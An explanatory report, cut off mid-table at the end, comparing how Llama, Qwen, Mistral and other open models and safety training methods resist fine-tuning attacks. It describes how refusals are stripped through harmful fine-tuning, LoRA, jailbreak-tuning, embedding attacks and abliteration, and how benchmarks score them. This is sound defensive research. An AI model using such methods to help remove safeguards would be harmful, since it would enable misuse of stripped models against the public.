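# Which language model families and safety training methods best resist fine-tuning attacks

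## What a fine-tuning attack is and how resistance to it is measured

Large language models produce text by predicting it one piece at a time. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training. Most developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or weapons. A fine-tuning attack is further training that makes such a model comply with harmful requests. It may be deliberate, or it may happen by accident when someone adapts the model to other work. Researchers have compared how well different models and safety training methods resist these attacks, and their results depend a good deal on what they measure.

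### How a model acquires refusal and loses it

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document on almost any subject in that text, including dangerous ones. In post-training, they train the base model on instructions paired with good answers, and then commonly on judgments of which of two answers is better. This stage produces a chatbot's helpful manner and also its refusals, which are answers in which the model declines to do what the user asked.

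Post-training leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, concluded from a series of attacks that ordinary safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". If so, an attacker only has to make the model more willing to answer and doesn't need to teach it anything dangerous.

Fine-tuning works the same way as much of post-training, on less data. The person doing it supplies examples, each with a standing instruction *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the model should learn to give. Starting from the existing weights θ, training looks for a change Δθ that makes this sum over all the examples as small as possible:

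−Σ log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*; θ + Δθ)

Here *p* is the probability that the changed model gives to the wanted answer, so the sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more likely. The sum has no term for preserving refusals, so if the wanted answers comply with harmful requests, the model learns to comply. Qi and colleagues found that the model then also complied with harmful requests that were not in the training examples.

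Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory. It freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the two thin matrices have 65,536 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. LoRA therefore lets people with modest hardware fine-tune large models.

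Tampering is a broader term than fine-tuning attack and covers any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. One example is abliteration, which removes the internal direction responsible for refusal from the weights without any training. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such changes while the model stays useful.

### Who does the fine-tuning

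Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An attacker who does so chooses the data, method and length of training, and can discard a failed attempt and start again in private. The developer cannot patch a copy someone has already downloaded, so any protection must be in the weights at release.

A customer of a closed model has much less control over fine-tuning. The provider keeps the weights, trains the model on examples that the customer uploads, and sells access to the result. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the only training setting they could choose was the number of passes through their data. A provider can also screen the uploads, test the fine-tuned model and withdraw it. A closed model's resistance therefore depends partly on the service around it, which the provider can change at any time.

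Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the developer means no harm and the data are harmless, as when a company wants a model to write better product descriptions or answer tax questions. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5, which they call the harmfulness rate, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. With a second collection, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Deliberate attacks made the models far more harmful than this.

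It is less clear why harmless data erodes safety. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training only for helpfulness may make it less cautious, but they do not decide between the two. In every fine-tuning run on harmless data, the model complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, so a developer who spot-checks the tuned model on some other topic could miss the change.

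Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also report that purely harmless samples can compromise the safety of instruction-tuned models. They use "fine-tuning attack" only for manipulation by an attacker, and "safety alignment drift" for any general shift in a model's refusals after further training, including a shift toward refusing too much. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-intentioned developers probably do not know they are deploying a less safe model.

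### Scoring a harmful answer

The simplest way to measure an attack's success is to count the answers that contain no refusal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that searching for refusal phrases overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with human ratings. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around refusal) that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

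Their alternative, the StrongREJECT score, has a second language model read each request and answer and give three ratings: whether the answer is a refusal (0 or 1), how specific it is (1 to 5) and how convincing it is (1 to 5). The original paper rescales the last two ratings to run from 0 to 1, averages them, and multiplies by zero if the model refused. In terms of the raw ratings, that comes to

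score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

Suppose someone asks a fine-tuned model how to sell forged concert tickets, and it answers without refusing. The grader rates the answer 4 for specificity, because it gives actual steps, and 3 for convincingness, because one of the steps would plainly fail. The score is (1 − 0) × (4 + 3 − 2) / 8 = 0.625. A refusal would have scored 0, as would an answer that agreed to help but then gave nonsense, with ratings of 1 and 1.

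A model's published score is an average over many requests, so a 0.5 may mean that it refused half of them and answered the rest perfectly, or that it gave middling answers to all of them. Scales also differ. The UK government's evaluation library, on its page for *StrongREJECT*, applies the formula without rescaling, so scores run up to 5. On that scale, the forged-ticket answer would get 3.5, and the nonsense would get 1 instead of 0.

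Souly and colleagues found that their StrongREJECT score differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average, less than any earlier automatic method they tried. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluators and found StrongREJECT consistently good, though a newer one called JADES did best. It also found that the choice of evaluator can change whether an attack is judged to have worked.

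The test has 313 requests, enough to estimate a model's average score to within about 0.05 with 90% confidence in the worst case, so models whose scores differ by 0.02 or 0.03 may well be tied. The questions were chosen so that a person with internet access could answer them well within an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model no longer refuses, but weak evidence that it could help with something hard, such as making a weapon.

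### Why an attack must leave the model able

Training hard enough to remove every refusal can also badly damage the model. The StrongREJECT score reflects some of this damage because it rates how specific and convincing a response is, and babble is neither. But it does not rate whether the response is true, and under its rubric, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), graders choose the higher number when in doubt. So fluent, detailed instructions can score well even if they are wrong.

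For *TAMPERBENCH*, a benchmark of attacks on open-weight models, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and picked a run based only on its StrongREJECT score, choosing the highest. The resulting model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, had dropped from 59% to 18%. Blind guessing would get about 10%, so the model was compliant but of little use.

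They therefore apply a utility limit, counting an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than a tenth of its original value. The figure is a convention, and a limit of 20% let the attacks reach higher scores. People who want abusive messages can also tolerate a less capable model than people who want working malware. But without some limit, a comparison would favor the attacks that damage the model most.

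### What "resists best" can mean

One way to rank models is by the worst result, the highest harmfulness score that any attack in a set achieves within the utility limit. This suits open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can try every method and keep the best copy. The average over all the attacks better represents an attacker who tries one method and gives up if it fails, and Hossain and colleagues read it as a sign of how much searching an attacker would have to do. Suppose three attacks bring model A to scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and bring model B to 0.6 each time. Model A has the better average, 0.4 against 0.6, but its worst result is 0.9 against model B's 0.6. For an open-weight release I would rely more on the worst case, but a developer worried about accidents might reasonably choose the average score after fine-tuning on harmless data.

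Resistance can also be measured by the number of examples or training steps an attack needs. A test that uses only a short training run can rank two models in the wrong order for an attacker who trains longer. In tests by Qi and colleagues, training on ten openly harmful examples gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a harmfulness rate of 88.8% and Llama-2-7b-Chat a rate of 50.0%. With ten other examples that contained no openly harmful text, a short run left GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.3% and the Llama model at 54.2%. A longer run on the same ten examples raised the rates to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.2% for the Llama model.

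Finally, a model may resist if attackers can remove its refusals only by making it lose much of its ability, which leaves it less useful to them. This loss should be measured separately from any ability the defence itself removed before the attack. For example, TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, lowered the worst score in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, but the defended model was already much worse at MMLU-Pro before it was attacked. Very small models can also look resistant because they give poorer answers than larger ones, even though they comply about as often.

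### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

The developer of an open-weight model builds a defence into the weights and usually publishes a description of it, which an attacker can read before choosing an attack. A test that uses only the attacks the developer had in mind therefore leaves out others that a serious attacker could use. An adaptive attack is one chosen or tuned against the particular defence being tested.

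Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside teams who tried to break the best defences found resistance to several hundred. The gap need not reflect bad faith, because people who build a defence tend to stop looking for weaknesses once their own attacks fail, while outside teams keep trying.

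Fraser and colleagues found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A single attack may fail only through bad luck, so a fair test repeats it with different settings and reports the strongest result. Even then, a model that passes has only been shown to resist the methods these attackers tried in the time they had.

### Why the question matters in 2026

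Open-weight models are now capable enough that it matters whether they refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models and called their technical safeguards immature. In June 2026, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on agentic tasks, at roughly half the running cost. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in September. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests when its safety restrictions were removed.

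Many people who want such a model can download one instead of attacking one themselves. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The copies are stored in other accounts and on other sites, so they remain available when someone takes the original down. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of the ten models it studied.

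These counts are poor evidence about which family resists least. Llama accounts for 52% of the stripped models that 10a Labs traced to Western developers, and Qwen accounts for 80% of those from Chinese developers, but 10a Labs attributed Qwen's share mainly to its wide use. Researchers have to run the same attacks on each family to learn whether one is harder to strip than another.

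## Twenty-one open models under the same attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to let researchers run the same attacks on many models and score the results in the same way. They published it in February 2026 and presented a revised version later that year at KDD, a data-mining conference. The KDD version uses stronger attacks, which nearly eliminate the differences between Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of similar size.

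### The models and the attacks

The 21 models have between 0.6 billion (0.6B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters. Eight are Qwen3 models from Alibaba, six are Llama 3 models from Meta, and two are 7B models from Mistral AI. Each size appears both as a base model and as a post-trained model. The remaining five are copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the post-trained 8B Llama, to which other researchers had added a defence. Hossain and colleagues call Llama's safety training substantial and list the details for Qwen and Mistral as unknown, so a reader could not tell which training choice had caused a difference between the families.

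Two of the nine kinds of tampering, full fine-tuning and LoRA on ordinary book text, are harmless in intent and represent a developer adapting the model to other work. Three train the model openly on harmful requests and compliant answers. One of these uses full fine-tuning, another uses LoRA, and the third uses French instead of English. Three more are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak to the training examples so that the model learns to comply with that kind of prompt. The last is an embedding attack, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model until the model complies.

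Training settings that work well for an attack on a Llama model may work badly on a Qwen model, so Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of every fine-tuning attack on every model, using a search program that picked more promising settings based on the scores of earlier trials. Eight attacks on 21 models required 6,720 training runs. From each set of 40, they discarded the runs that broke the 10% utility limit and kept the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score.

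The researchers did not do such a search for the embedding attack, because each run takes seven or eight times as much computing as a fine-tuning run. They used a single configuration that had worked well in earlier research, so the attack's scores probably understate what a persistent attacker could do.

### Results by family

In the KDD version, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack that stayed within the utility limit. The worst scores for the undefended 7B and 8B models ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and their averages over the malicious attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.85. For comparison, a model that never refused and averaged 4.4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness would score 0.85. A single StrongREJECT score can be off by about 0.05 in either direction, so these differences are too small to justify preferring one family to another.

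The February scores were further apart. The table lists the scores given in the paper's text for undefended 7B and 8B models, with the KDD ranges in the last row. For Mistral, the text includes only the worst result.

| Family | Model | Average over malicious attacks | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.83 | 0.91 |
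| Qwen3 | Qwen3-8B (post-trained) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 0.89 |
| All three, KDD version | Undefended 7B and 8B models | 0.82–0.85 | 0.86–0.90 |

In February, Llama-3-8B-Base looked like the most resistant of these models, although Hossain and colleagues warned that many of the differences were small and might not be statistically significant. Under the KDD attacks, its average rose from 0.70 to at least 0.82, level with the others. The February attacks used between 64 and 300 harmful examples, depending on the attack. The KDD version used 1,350 for every fine-tuning attack and also allowed longer training, so the extra data may not explain the whole rise. But the averages of the four Llama and Qwen models spanned 0.13 in February and at most 0.03 under the KDD attacks. The simplest explanation is that much of the apparent difference between families arose because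 the February attacks were not at full strength.

Fine-tuning on harmless text separated the families more clearly. In the February version, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning, while the Llama-3-8B variants averaged between 0.41 and 0.62. This is the best evidence in the study for preferring one family, and it would matter to a company that wants to adapt a model without losing its refusals. But Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings here too, which an honest developer would not do, so their figures are closer to the worst result a developer could get in 40 tries than to a typical one.

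### Starting safety and resistance

Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 in the KDD version before any attack. People can usually get harmful answers from it just by asking. The attacks still made it worse, bringing its score to 0.89 in February, among the highest in the study.

The rise in a model's score under attack mostly reflects how much safety the model had to lose. Mistral-7B-Instruct starts at 0.64, and no undefended model of its size went above 0.90, so its score can have risen by at most 0.26. A model that went from 0.10 to 0.86 would have risen by 0.76, nearly three times as much, but it would be far safer to deploy as released and slightly less compliant after the attack. When an attacker has the weights, the final score matters, and Mistral's is roughly level with those of Llama and Qwen. Its starting score, which matters much more to someone deploying the model unchanged, is poor.

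A low starting score does not always mean that a model is safe, either. Mistral-7B-Base scored 0.33 in February, about half the post-trained version's score. Hossain and colleagues read its answers and concluded that the base model was probably bad at following instructions. It often failed to answer harmful requests usefully, as it would have with harmless ones. Fine-tuning can fix that, because examples that teach a model to comply also teach it how to answer.

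### Which attacks did most damage

Jailbreak-tuning was typically the most severe attack in the February version, even though only a small fraction of its training examples were harmful. A plausible reason is that jailbreak-tuning only has to teach the model to comply with one kind of prompt, while ordinary harmful fine-tuning has to weaken its refusals in general.

However, the attacks in the February ranking differed in the amount of harmful material as well as in kind. The direct attacks in English used 64 harmful examples, the French attack used 300, and jailbreak-tuning used about 100 among thousands of harmless ones. To check how much this could matter, Hossain and colleagues gave a LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64. The best runs then reached about 0.7, higher than before, with similar general ability. The KDD version removed most of the imbalance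 by using the same number of examples for every attack, and it no longer mixed harmless examples into jailbreak-tuning. The three most damaging attacks then averaged 0.84, 0.82 and 0.81. These means are so close that their order hardly matters to a defender, who would have to stop all three attacks.

In 14 of the 21 models in the February tests, LoRA did at least as much harm as full fine-tuning on the same data and left general ability as good or better. An attacker without the memory for full fine-tuning can therefore use LoRA and lose little or nothing in results. One likely explanation is that full fine-tuning can change every weight and so has more ways to damage a model, and the utility limit excludes the runs in which it did.

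Training in French worked about as well as training in English, although the StrongREJECT requests are in English. This fits earlier findings that a fine-tuning attack in one language weakens a model's refusals in all languages. A developer who tests and strengthens refusals only in English would therefore leave the model open to attacks in other languages.

The embedding attack had a comparatively mild effect on the 7B and 8B models, though it was the only attack run without a hyperparameter search. Fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to make models more harmful, while reducing their ability only slightly.

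### How the judge changes the order

The main scores in the KDD version come from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which rated each answer with the StrongREJECT rubric. Hossain and colleagues also scored the models with a second judge, a small model from Google's Gemma family that the StrongREJECT developers had trained to predict the rubric's overall score. Its average scores across the malicious attacks were 0.69 for Qwen3-8B, 0.72 for Qwen3-8B-Base, 0.73 for Llama-3-8B-Base and 0.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

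All four scores are 0.06 to 0.16 lower than the main judge's. These differences are at least twice the 0.03 gap between the undefended 7B and 8B models under the main judge. A reader who compared a Qwen score from one paper with a Llama score from another could easily find a family difference that came entirely from the choice of judge.

The second judge's scores for the four models also span 0.07 instead of at most 0.03, with both Qwen models below both Llama models. In the February table, Qwen3-8B-Base had the highest average of the four and Llama-3-8B-Base the lowest. Hossain and colleagues point out that the broad patterns survived the change of judge, including a difference between base and post-trained models that runs in opposite directions in the two families. But the order of the individual 8B models changed across judges and versions, so it is not a good basis for choosing between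 them.

### How the utility limit changes the order

The limit is relative, so the loss a model is allowed depends on its starting score. Qwen3-8B starts at 59% on MMLU-Pro and may fall to about 53%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at 44% and may fall to just under 40%. If both end with the same StrongREJECT score, the tampered Qwen model is still more capable and may be more useful to a criminal, so ranking models by resistance does not rank them by danger.

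When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit to 20% in the February version, scores rose most sharply for three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B) and a Llama model with a defence called Triplet. So part of Qwen's apparent resistance is that attacks which remove more of its refusals also damage its abilities more than the stricter limit allows. This kind of resistance helps mainly against attackers who need a capable model.

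Full fine-tuning on harmful examples, with no limit applied, lowered Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%. Ranking attacks by StrongREJECT score alone would put this run above others that left the model working.

The measurement of ability is rough enough that a few lucky or unlucky answers can decide whether a run counts. In February, Hossain and colleagues used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions to keep the cost down. Qwen3-8B gets about 83 of them right and can lose 8 before a run is excluded, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets about 62 right and can lose 6.

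MMLU-Pro may also not measure the abilities that matter for misuse. The KDD version compares it with other tests across 48 pairs of a model and an attack. In the 28 pairs where MMLU-Pro scores fell by a tenth or more, scores for coding, mathematics, conversation and following instructions usually fell by a similar amount. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro scores. The utility limit therefore seems a reasonable guide to whether a tampered model can still write working code, but a poor guide to whether it can still help with laboratory work.

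### A score for the whole course of training

TamperBench scores a model once an attack is over. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this misses how long the safeguards lasted. A model that holds out for 400 training steps costs an attacker more than one that gives way after 50, even if both end in the same state. Their benchmark tests a model at the start of an attack and after every 100 steps, up to 500, and combines the results in a tamper resistance integral:

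TRI = ∫₀ᵀ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*

Here *t* is the point reached in training and *T* is the end. Safety is the share of questions the model gets wrong on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Capability is average accuracy on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The published values are all below 1, which implies that time is measured as a fraction of the whole run.

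Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by capability at each point in the attack, then add up the products over time, so a model gets no credit for being capable early and safe later, once it has stopped working. Suppose that the product starts at 0.4 for two models and ends at 0.1 for both. If the first model drops after 400 of the 500 steps, its integral is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the second drops after 50 steps, its integral is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, although both models would score the same if tested only at the end.

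The ranking covers eleven models and averages their scores over four attacks that train on biology material. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini came first with 0.358, followed by Qwen3-1.7B with 0.334. Gemma 2 2B came ninth with 0.212. Three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences came third, sixth and last.

Six undefended models appear in both benchmarks, except that the 8B Llama is version 3.1 in one and version 3 in the other. The table shows each model's integral next to its average StrongREJECT score over TamperBench's malicious attacks, as given by the second judge. A higher integral or a lower StrongREJECT score means more resistance.

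| Post-trained model | Tamper resistance integral | Rank | StrongREJECT average after attack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.334 | 1 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.320 | 2 | 0.78 | 6 |
| Llama 8B | 0.316 | 3 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.284 | 4 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 5 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.194 | 6 | 0.74 | 4 |

The six models rank differently by the integral than by StrongREJECT. The rank correlation between the two orders is −0.37, but six models are too few to distinguish this from no relation. The 3B Llama is second by the integral and last by StrongREJECT, while the smallest Qwen model is fifth by the integral and first by StrongREJECT.

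The main reason is probably that StrongREJECT measures whether a model will answer harmful requests, while WMDP-bio tests whether it knows certain facts. A model that would refuse to explain those facts may still pick the right option in an exam. Dahlgren and Muhamed consider an attacker who tries to restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has removed, but eight of their eleven models are ordinary releases without such a defence. For those eight, the integral largely reflects how much biology they already knew and how further training changed their scores.

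The formula can also favour models of moderate ability. Suppose a model gets the same share of questions right, *a*, on the biology test and on the general ones. The product is then *a*(1 − *a*), which peaks at 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 and falls to 0.21 when *a* is 0.3 or 0.7, so a model that kept improving on both would eventually score lower. This may help explain why Qwen3-1.7B beat both the smaller and the larger Qwen3 models, a result that Dahlgren and Muhamed take as a sign that resistance does not depend on size. They suggest that Phi-3-mini did well because Microsoft trained it on carefully made synthetic text, but they did not test this.

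Answers that the grader cannot use count as wrong, and therefore as safe. The Llama model defended with TAR had an average safety of 0.917, so it got about 8% of the biology questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that scores this far below chance has usually stopped answering in the required format, in which case its safety score is not evidence of what it knows. The model still ranked last when safety was multiplied by capability, because its capability averaged only 0.144.

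The scores in the middle of the ranking are too close to order the models reliably. The models in third, fourth and fifth place are only 0.005 apart, while changing a single training setting moved the 8B Llama's score by 0.022, from 0.314 to 0.292. Dahlgren and Muhamed consider the ranking stable because the full range, from 0.145 to 0.358, is much larger than that change, which supports a difference between the top and the bottom. They also used one set of training settings for every model, whereas Hossain and colleagues searched through 40 sets, so a model may have placed well because the single set did not suit an attack on it.

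Measuring throughout an attack is still a good idea, because safety and ability sometimes recovered for a while in these tests before falling again. An attacker who saves copies of the model along the way can keep the most useful one, which a test at the end could miss. For that case, safety at the point where the model is least safe within the utility limit would be a better measure than the integral, which averages over the run.

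### The models these benchmarks leave out

The University of Waterloo's press release about TamperBench, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 models as leading and among the most popular. They may well be popular, but none has more than 8 billion parameters, and the newest family, Qwen3, dates from spring 2025. TamperBench's main comparison doesn't include Gemma, gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight family) or any model like GLM-5.2. The KDD version adds some results for models of 32B to 70B but still leaves out most large models. In the release, the lead author, Saad Hossain, cautiously concludes that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model stays safe.

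*The Safety Gap Toolkit* tests larger models too, covering Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 405B parameters. The study removed the models' safeguards in several ways and measured what they could then do in biochemistry and hacking. The gap between the intact and stripped models widened with size, which suggests that TamperBench's results on small models understate the danger of removing safeguards from larger ones. The study does not extend TamperBench's ranking, because it tests Qwen2.5 rather than the newer Qwen3 and compares dangerous abilities as well as refusals.

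There is less evidence on Gemma. It appears only once in these rankings, where a 2B model placed ninth of eleven by the integral on a test of biology knowledge. *Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google's Open AI Models* reports on an investigation by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety research group, which found that free tools could strip the protections from open models in under ten minutes, and that people were using altered versions of Meta's and Google's models to produce malicious software and plans for biological weapons. This is good reason to doubt that Google's open models are immune, but it provides no score to compare with those of Llama or Qwen.

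Among more recent releases, GLM-5.3 also lost its refusals in Anthropic's test. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models. Nothing in TamperBench contradicts that, but the conclusion extrapolates from small models to large ones, and from families that researchers have attacked systematically to others that they have attacked once or twice.

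## Whether the ordinary safety training method matters

One of the many training differences between model families is how developers teach refusal, and this might affect resistance to fine-tuning attacks. Developers often combine three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a second model to predict preferences. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) explains that developers like DPO because RLHF takes a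 lot of computing and works less well when the second model is inaccurate.

### Three models with different safety training

*Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2025) studies three 7B models whose developers had used different training methods. Llama-2-7B-chat had both supervised training and RLHF. Beaver-7B had only RLHF, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had only supervised training, on data that its developer did not specify.

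The researchers ran each attack three times and asked the resulting models 50 harmful questions from StrongREJECT. A classifier marked each answer as harmful or not, so the results are percentages of harmful answers, not StrongREJECT scores. Each figure in the table is the model's starting value plus the change the researchers reported.

| Model | Safety training | Before | LoRA, 100 harmful examples | LoRA, 10 examples from a milder set | Full fine-tuning, 1,000 maths problems |
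|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Supervised and RLHF | 2% | 88% | 8% | 10% |
| Beaver-7B | RLHF | 40% | 86% | 48% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Supervised | 64% | 92% | 89% | 90% |

The models were 62 points apart before the attacks and 6 points apart after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. This fine-tuning changed their general ability by less than a point. With 50 questions, sampling error alone is about nine points either way, so the 6-point gap is too small to rank the three methods.

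Weaker attacks did separate the models, but not in a consistent order. Llama's score barely changed after training on ten examples from the milder set, but rose to 91% after training on ten from a more harmful set. Training on ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful raised Llama's score from 2% to 39% and lowered Beaver's from 40% to 29%. Attacks that edit specific facts or associations in the weights also worked on Llama but largely failed on the other two models.

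Gong and colleagues also tried to repair the models after the maths training, using 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe answers. This supervised training brought Mistral down from 90% to 76%, but raised Beaver from 48% to 63% and Llama from 10% to 61%. The researchers concluded that it had damaged the safety established by RLHF. If so, adding one ordinary safety method to another can make a model less safe.

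The study is a weak test of safety training methods because it uses only one model for each method, and the models also differ in their pretraining and amount of safety data. Mistral's developer put little emphasis on safety training, so the model's poor starting score may be due to how little safety training it had rather than to the supervised method. A proper test would train copies of one base model to refuse, using a different method for each copy and comparable data, and then run the same attacks on all of them.

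The study is also old for this field, but later models have followed the same pattern. In the study's repeats of the supervised attack, Llama-2-13B went from 2% to 89%, Llama-3-8B from 6% to 86%, and Qwen-2-7B from 30% to 80%. The TamperBench results on newer models showed even less difference between families.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It mainly studies supervised safety training, but it also tests a base Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO, to check whether the supervised method was to blame for the loss of safety. The DPO model gave no harmful answers on a standard test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions and answers, it gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests, and 5,000 examples raised this only to 68%. Switching to DPO does not solve the problem, though the experiment doesn't establish which method lasts longer. Llama-2-7B-chat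 lost much less of its safety after fine-tuning on 1,000 maths problems, perhaps because Meta's safety training was far more extensive, or because maths problems are less like ordinary chat.

### Base models and post-trained models

If post-training made refusals last, a post-trained model should be less harmful after an attack than its base model. Hossain and colleagues found this in Qwen3 but the reverse in Llama 3. Across the malicious attacks in the KDD version of TamperBench, the post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 on StrongREJECT and scored 0.85 at worst, compared with 0.84 and 0.89 for its base model. The other Qwen3 sizes followed the same pattern. The post-trained Llama models scored higher than their base models, clearly at 1B but only slightly at 3B and 8B.

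The sub-scores in this table help explain why. Refusal is the share of requests that the attacked model still declined, and the two quality ratings run from 1 to 5. The last column applies the StrongREJECT formula to these averages.

| Model after attack | Refusal | Specificity | Convincingness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.09 | 4.76 | 4.65 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B (post-trained) | 0.15 | 4.60 | 4.51 | 0.76 |
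| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.10 | 4.78 | 4.71 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.10 | 4.82 | 4.75 | 0.85 |

Refusals account for about three-fifths of the gap between the two Qwen3-4B models. The rest comes from harmful answers that were a little vaguer and less convincing. At 8B, the post-trained Qwen model refused 11% of requests and its base model refused 10%. About two-thirds of the post-trained model's small advantage came from poorer answers, so the advantage is weak evidence of durable safety training.

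The two 8B Llama models refused equally often, but the post-trained one gave better answers. The difference was larger at 1B, where the base model refused 20% of requests and scored 4.33 for specificity, while the post-trained model refused 12% and scored 4.71. Instruction training teaches a model to give clear, direct answers, and this skill survives the attack. Hossain and colleagues saw signs of this when they read ten answers from each of several models. After a LoRA attack, Llama-3-8B-Instruct replied directly to all ten requests, while its base model still began four of its answers by continuing the user's text.

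After the attacks, the 7B and 8B base models were about as harmful as the post-trained ones, which suggests that a developer would gain little protection by releasing only the base model. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of safety training, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and neither company released a version trained for only one of the two.

### Safety data that resembles the later data

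The choice of safety examples may matter as well as the training method. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lose their refusals faster when their safety data resemble the later fine-tuning data. Since companies rarely publish their safety data, the researchers built their own chat models from Llama 2 base models. They trained these models on 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 harmful prompts paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers.

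To measure resemblance, they ran each example through a chat model without safety training and took its internal activations at the last token, a token being the word or part of a word that a model handles as one unit. This gives a vector *f* for each example. The similarity of examples *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) / (‖*f*(*a*)‖ ‖*f*(*b*)‖)

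For each later fine-tuning task, they trained one model on the safety examples most similar to the task's data and another on the least similar. They then fine-tuned both on the task and measured the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests. The results below are for models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

| Later fine-tuning | 7B, most similar | 7B, least similar | 13B, most similar | 13B, least similar |
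|---|---|---|---|---|
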